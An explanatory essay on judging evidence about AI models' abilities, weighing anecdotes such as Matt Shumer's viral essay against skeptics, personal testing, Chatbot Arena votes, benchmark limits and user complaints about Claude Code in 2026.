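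### What makes a report stronger

A full transcript is probably the most useful thing a report can include. It shows what the user contributed and how often they had to correct the model, and is much harder to produce if the claim is false. The model's version and settings let others repeat the test. The number of tries can change the ratio from 12 to almost 1, as the table shows.

The speaker's interests matter because some people would say much the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose a vendor would praise a good model 95% of the time and a mediocre one 60% of the time. The vendor's praise is then only about 1.6 times as likely for a good model as for a mediocre one. If a customer with nothing to gain would praise a good model 50% of the time and a mediocre one 5% of the time, the customer's praise is 10 times as likely for a good model.

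An outside check protects against sincere mistakes, but it sometimes takes months. In January 2026 a senior engineer told Newport that Claude Code had changed his job overnight and guessed that a week's task now took two days. Months later he wrote that features he had built with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He had gone back to writing most of his code by hand. He was presumably honest both times, but in January his code had not yet had time to fail. He also admitted that it was easy to skip careful review, so the crashes are evidence about how he worked as well as about the model.

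A well-documented single trial falls between an anecdote and a benchmark. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for more trials of this kind, in real settings where software can't grade the result. In their first trial, they report, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, and a person had to fix one. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers decide in advance how much help people may give, then publish and analyze the agent's full logs. One app can't establish a success rate, but it is very good evidence that an agent can do nearly the whole job.

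### Matt Shumer's essay

Shumer, then chief executive of the AI startup OthersideAI, published his essay on 9 February 2026, and it drew more than 55 million views in a day (Kahn, 2026, *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*). In the version that Fortune ran, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), he says he is no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He says he describes an app in plain English and leaves for four hours, while the model writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and fixes what doesn't work. When he tests the result, he writes, "it's usually perfect".

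"Usually perfect" is a claim about a rate, but Shumer doesn't say how many apps he tried or how many needed corrections. He provides no transcript and doesn't name the app. Eadicicco reported in *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing* that some experts doubted the story partly because he was vague about the app and the model. Shumer then told CNN that he mainly used GPT-5.3 Codex and was working on a "medium to high complexity app" for testing. If he was the only one using the app, other people were unlikely to find its faults.

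He also had something to gain, since he ran an AI company, invested in the field, and invited readers to follow him for advice on which model to use. In 2024, AI researchers accused him of exaggerating the performance of his own model, and he apologized. The essay could still be true, but he might have written much the same one about a model that needed corrections half the time, so his "usually" deserves little weight. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made a similar objection to Kahn, saying that Shumer gave "no actual data" for his claim about complex apps.

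Shumer's implied claim that an agent can sometimes build and test a working app almost unaided has held up much better. Kapoor and colleagues documented something close to it three months later. Readers who dismissed the whole essay because of its author would have been wrong to reject this claim.

The essay's evidence about other professions is thinner. An unnamed managing partner at a law firm told Shumer that using AI was like having a team of associates. Another lawyer, a friend of Shumer's, keeps finding reasons why it won't work at his firm, which Shumer treats as reluctance to try. He also writes that anyone who still doubts AI's progress hasn't used current models, has an incentive to play them down, or is relying on experience from 2024. Someone who discards every unfavorable report on these grounds will be left with only favorable ones, whatever the truth is.

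Harry McCracken, who wrote Fast Company's *AI is still both more and less amazing than we think*, doesn't fit any of Shumer's three groups. On the day he read Shumer's essay, he asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Shumer had praised, to critique it, and the reply raised weaknesses he hadn't considered. That day, the same model also kept attributing newspaper comics to the wrong cartoonists, so McCracken could have truthfully posted either story alone.

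Shumer forecast that law, finance, medicine and other office work would follow programming, and that within six months AI would do nearly perfectly anything it "kind of" did at the time. Kahn objected that software can test code automatically but can't test a legal argument or a treatment plan. Even human experts who graded AI's professional work for GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, agreed with one another only about 71% of the time. Ten months after the forecast, models have become far better at programming, but none of the six that Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for employees on any task. Shumer's six-month timeline was too short, at least for work like Epoch's.

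### A skeptic's account

James Bennett, a programmer who builds database-backed web applications, published a skeptical essay, *Let's talk about LLMs*, in April 2026. Bennett sees little gain from language models in this work because most of the time goes into finding out what people want, planning, testing and reviewing. Bennett labels this an anecdote.

By the same rules, Bennett's report is no stronger than Shumer's. Bennett doesn't name a model, count any tries or include a transcript, and admits never having tracked how the time divides up. Bennett has no product to sell but is defending a theory. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, and Bennett writes that anyone who accepts this argument must also apply it to language models. Bennett therefore had reason to expect a small gain,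 and may not have looked hard for a large one.

Bennett's case rests on broader evidence rather than the anecdote. Brooks estimated that coding takes only a sixth of the time on a software project. If so, cutting coding time to zero would make the project just 1.2 times as fast. Bennett also cites industry reports, mostly two that supporters of AI coding had recommended, so it's less likely that Bennett picked only evidence that suited the argument. One, from the software company CircleCI, found that most teams' output had barely risen and that only 70.8% of attempts to merge changes into the main version of a program succeeded, the lowest share in over five years.

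These figures are better evidence about software teams than either writer's experience, but they don't isolate the effect of AI. The calculation from Brooks also assumes that models speed up only coding, while current agents test and review code too. Some people say that older studies no longer apply because the newest models are much better. Bennett's weakest argument is that these people have said this before and been wrong, so they shouldn't be believed now. Past exaggeration doesn't show that the latest models are no better, and METR's measurements show that they are. Bennett's anecdote supports only the narrow claim that one experienced web developer noticed little benefit by early 2026.

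### Trusting one's own use

People who rely on their own experience avoid some of these problems. They know how many times they tried, they remember at least some of the failures, and the tasks are their own. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical. It found that 82% had tested models informally with their own prompts, and 86% had met a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) interviewed people who build products on language models. None reported using large general benchmark suites to evaluate a product in use, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless". Teams repeatedly consulted experts in the relevant field instead.

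Practitioners who disagree about which model is better may have good reason to. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote benchmark coding problems to suit different kinds of user and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. Judged from a beginner's point of view, GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in only 3% of comparisons with the original prompts, but in 77% with prompts written for a beginner. With neutrally reworded prompts the figure was 6%, so the change came from fitting the prompt to the user. Because the users were simulated and the problems were short, the study shows only that the preferred model can change, and real people may differ.

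Most people test models too little to compare them reliably. Suppose one model succeeds at 75% of someone's tasks and another at 60%. If the person tries each on ten tasks, the weaker model will do at least as well about 30% of the time. The person also has to judge the results correctly, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster.

### Pooling many users' votes

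Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, tries to keep the advantages of personal use while removing the small samples. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then gives each model a strength, *a* for model A and *b* for model B, chosen so that this formula fits the votes as closely as possible:

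chance that A beats B = *e*^*a* ÷ (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*)

On the scale that Arena publishes, a lead of 100 points means that a model wins about 64% of the time.

Arena's voters can't be swayed by a model's reputation, and the site records a model's defeats as well as its victories. But pooling votes can't remove a bias that most voters share. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), votes of this kind reward answers that seem helpful but do much less to ensure that the answers are correct. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy found Claude 3.5 one of the best models for everyday use, though it ranked much lower on Arena, where small models with little knowledge of the world appeared near the top. One user's experience can't overturn a ranking based on thousands of votes, but it can suggest that the user and the voters want different things.

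Reporting bias also affects Arena, a leaderboard meant to avoid it, because companies can choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models, found that some companies privately tested many versions, 27 in one case, and released only the best performer.

Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test several versions. It estimated that the advantage was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equally good one from 50% to about 51.6%. It said the bias disappears as new votes come in, and promised to label some scores provisional until then. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Arena was defending its business and the auditors had begun their work after noticing that Arena seemed to be showing their own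 model too rarely, according to a passage from the audit that Willison quotes.

Arena is right that fresh votes remove luck. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and publishes the one with the luckiest score, that score will fall as new votes come in. But if the versions differ, the company can pick the one voters like best, and that advantage will last whether or not the model is better at anything else. Deliberate cheating is also possible. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations on Arena's data in which a combination of strategic votes, prompts and extra models raised a model by up to 45 places.

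Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Repeat voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

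Pooled votes are therefore better evidence that one model beats another than that either is good enough. The study also weakens mass complaints as evidence that a model has declined, since thousands of people may complain separately because they have all got used to better models. Comparing the model with others known not to have changed can help. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged pairs to correct for the general trend, the average rise for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Their data predate today's models and can't show whether voters raised their standards or looked more closely for flaws.

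### Where benchmarks fail

Measurements, which Bennett and others who discount anecdotes usually prefer, can also be weak evidence for the claims people draw from them. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what models do in practice, because benchmarks favor tasks that are short, cheap to run, precisely specified and easy for software to grade. Those are also the tasks that companies can most easily train a model to do well. A poor setup can also hide a model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 13% to 99% with different harnesses.

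A score based on hundreds of runs may depend on very few distinct successes, much as hundreds of posts may repeat one story. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview fully exploited a version of the Firefox browser 72% of the time. Nearly all of those attacks used the same two bugs, and when Anthropic removed those bugs, the figure fell to 4.4%.

### When users noticed first

In March and April 2026, Anthropic's own tests missed faults in Claude Code that users were already complaining about. Before the company lowered the default reasoning effort, its tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence on most tasks, but users soon wrote that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. A bug that erased Claude's earlier reasoning got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause,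 partly because two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug.

Claude Code users described wildly different symptoms because there were three separate faults, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Their complaints would have been easy to dismiss, since inconsistent stories can be a sign that nothing is wrong. Some users also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. This seemed to be a different problem, but Anthropic now believes that one of the three faults, a memory bug, caused it by preventing requests from reusing stored work.

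Users can be right that something has changed and wrong about why. One user published a detailed analysis that blamed a February update for reducing how much Claude thought. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the update only hid the thinking and didn't reduce it.
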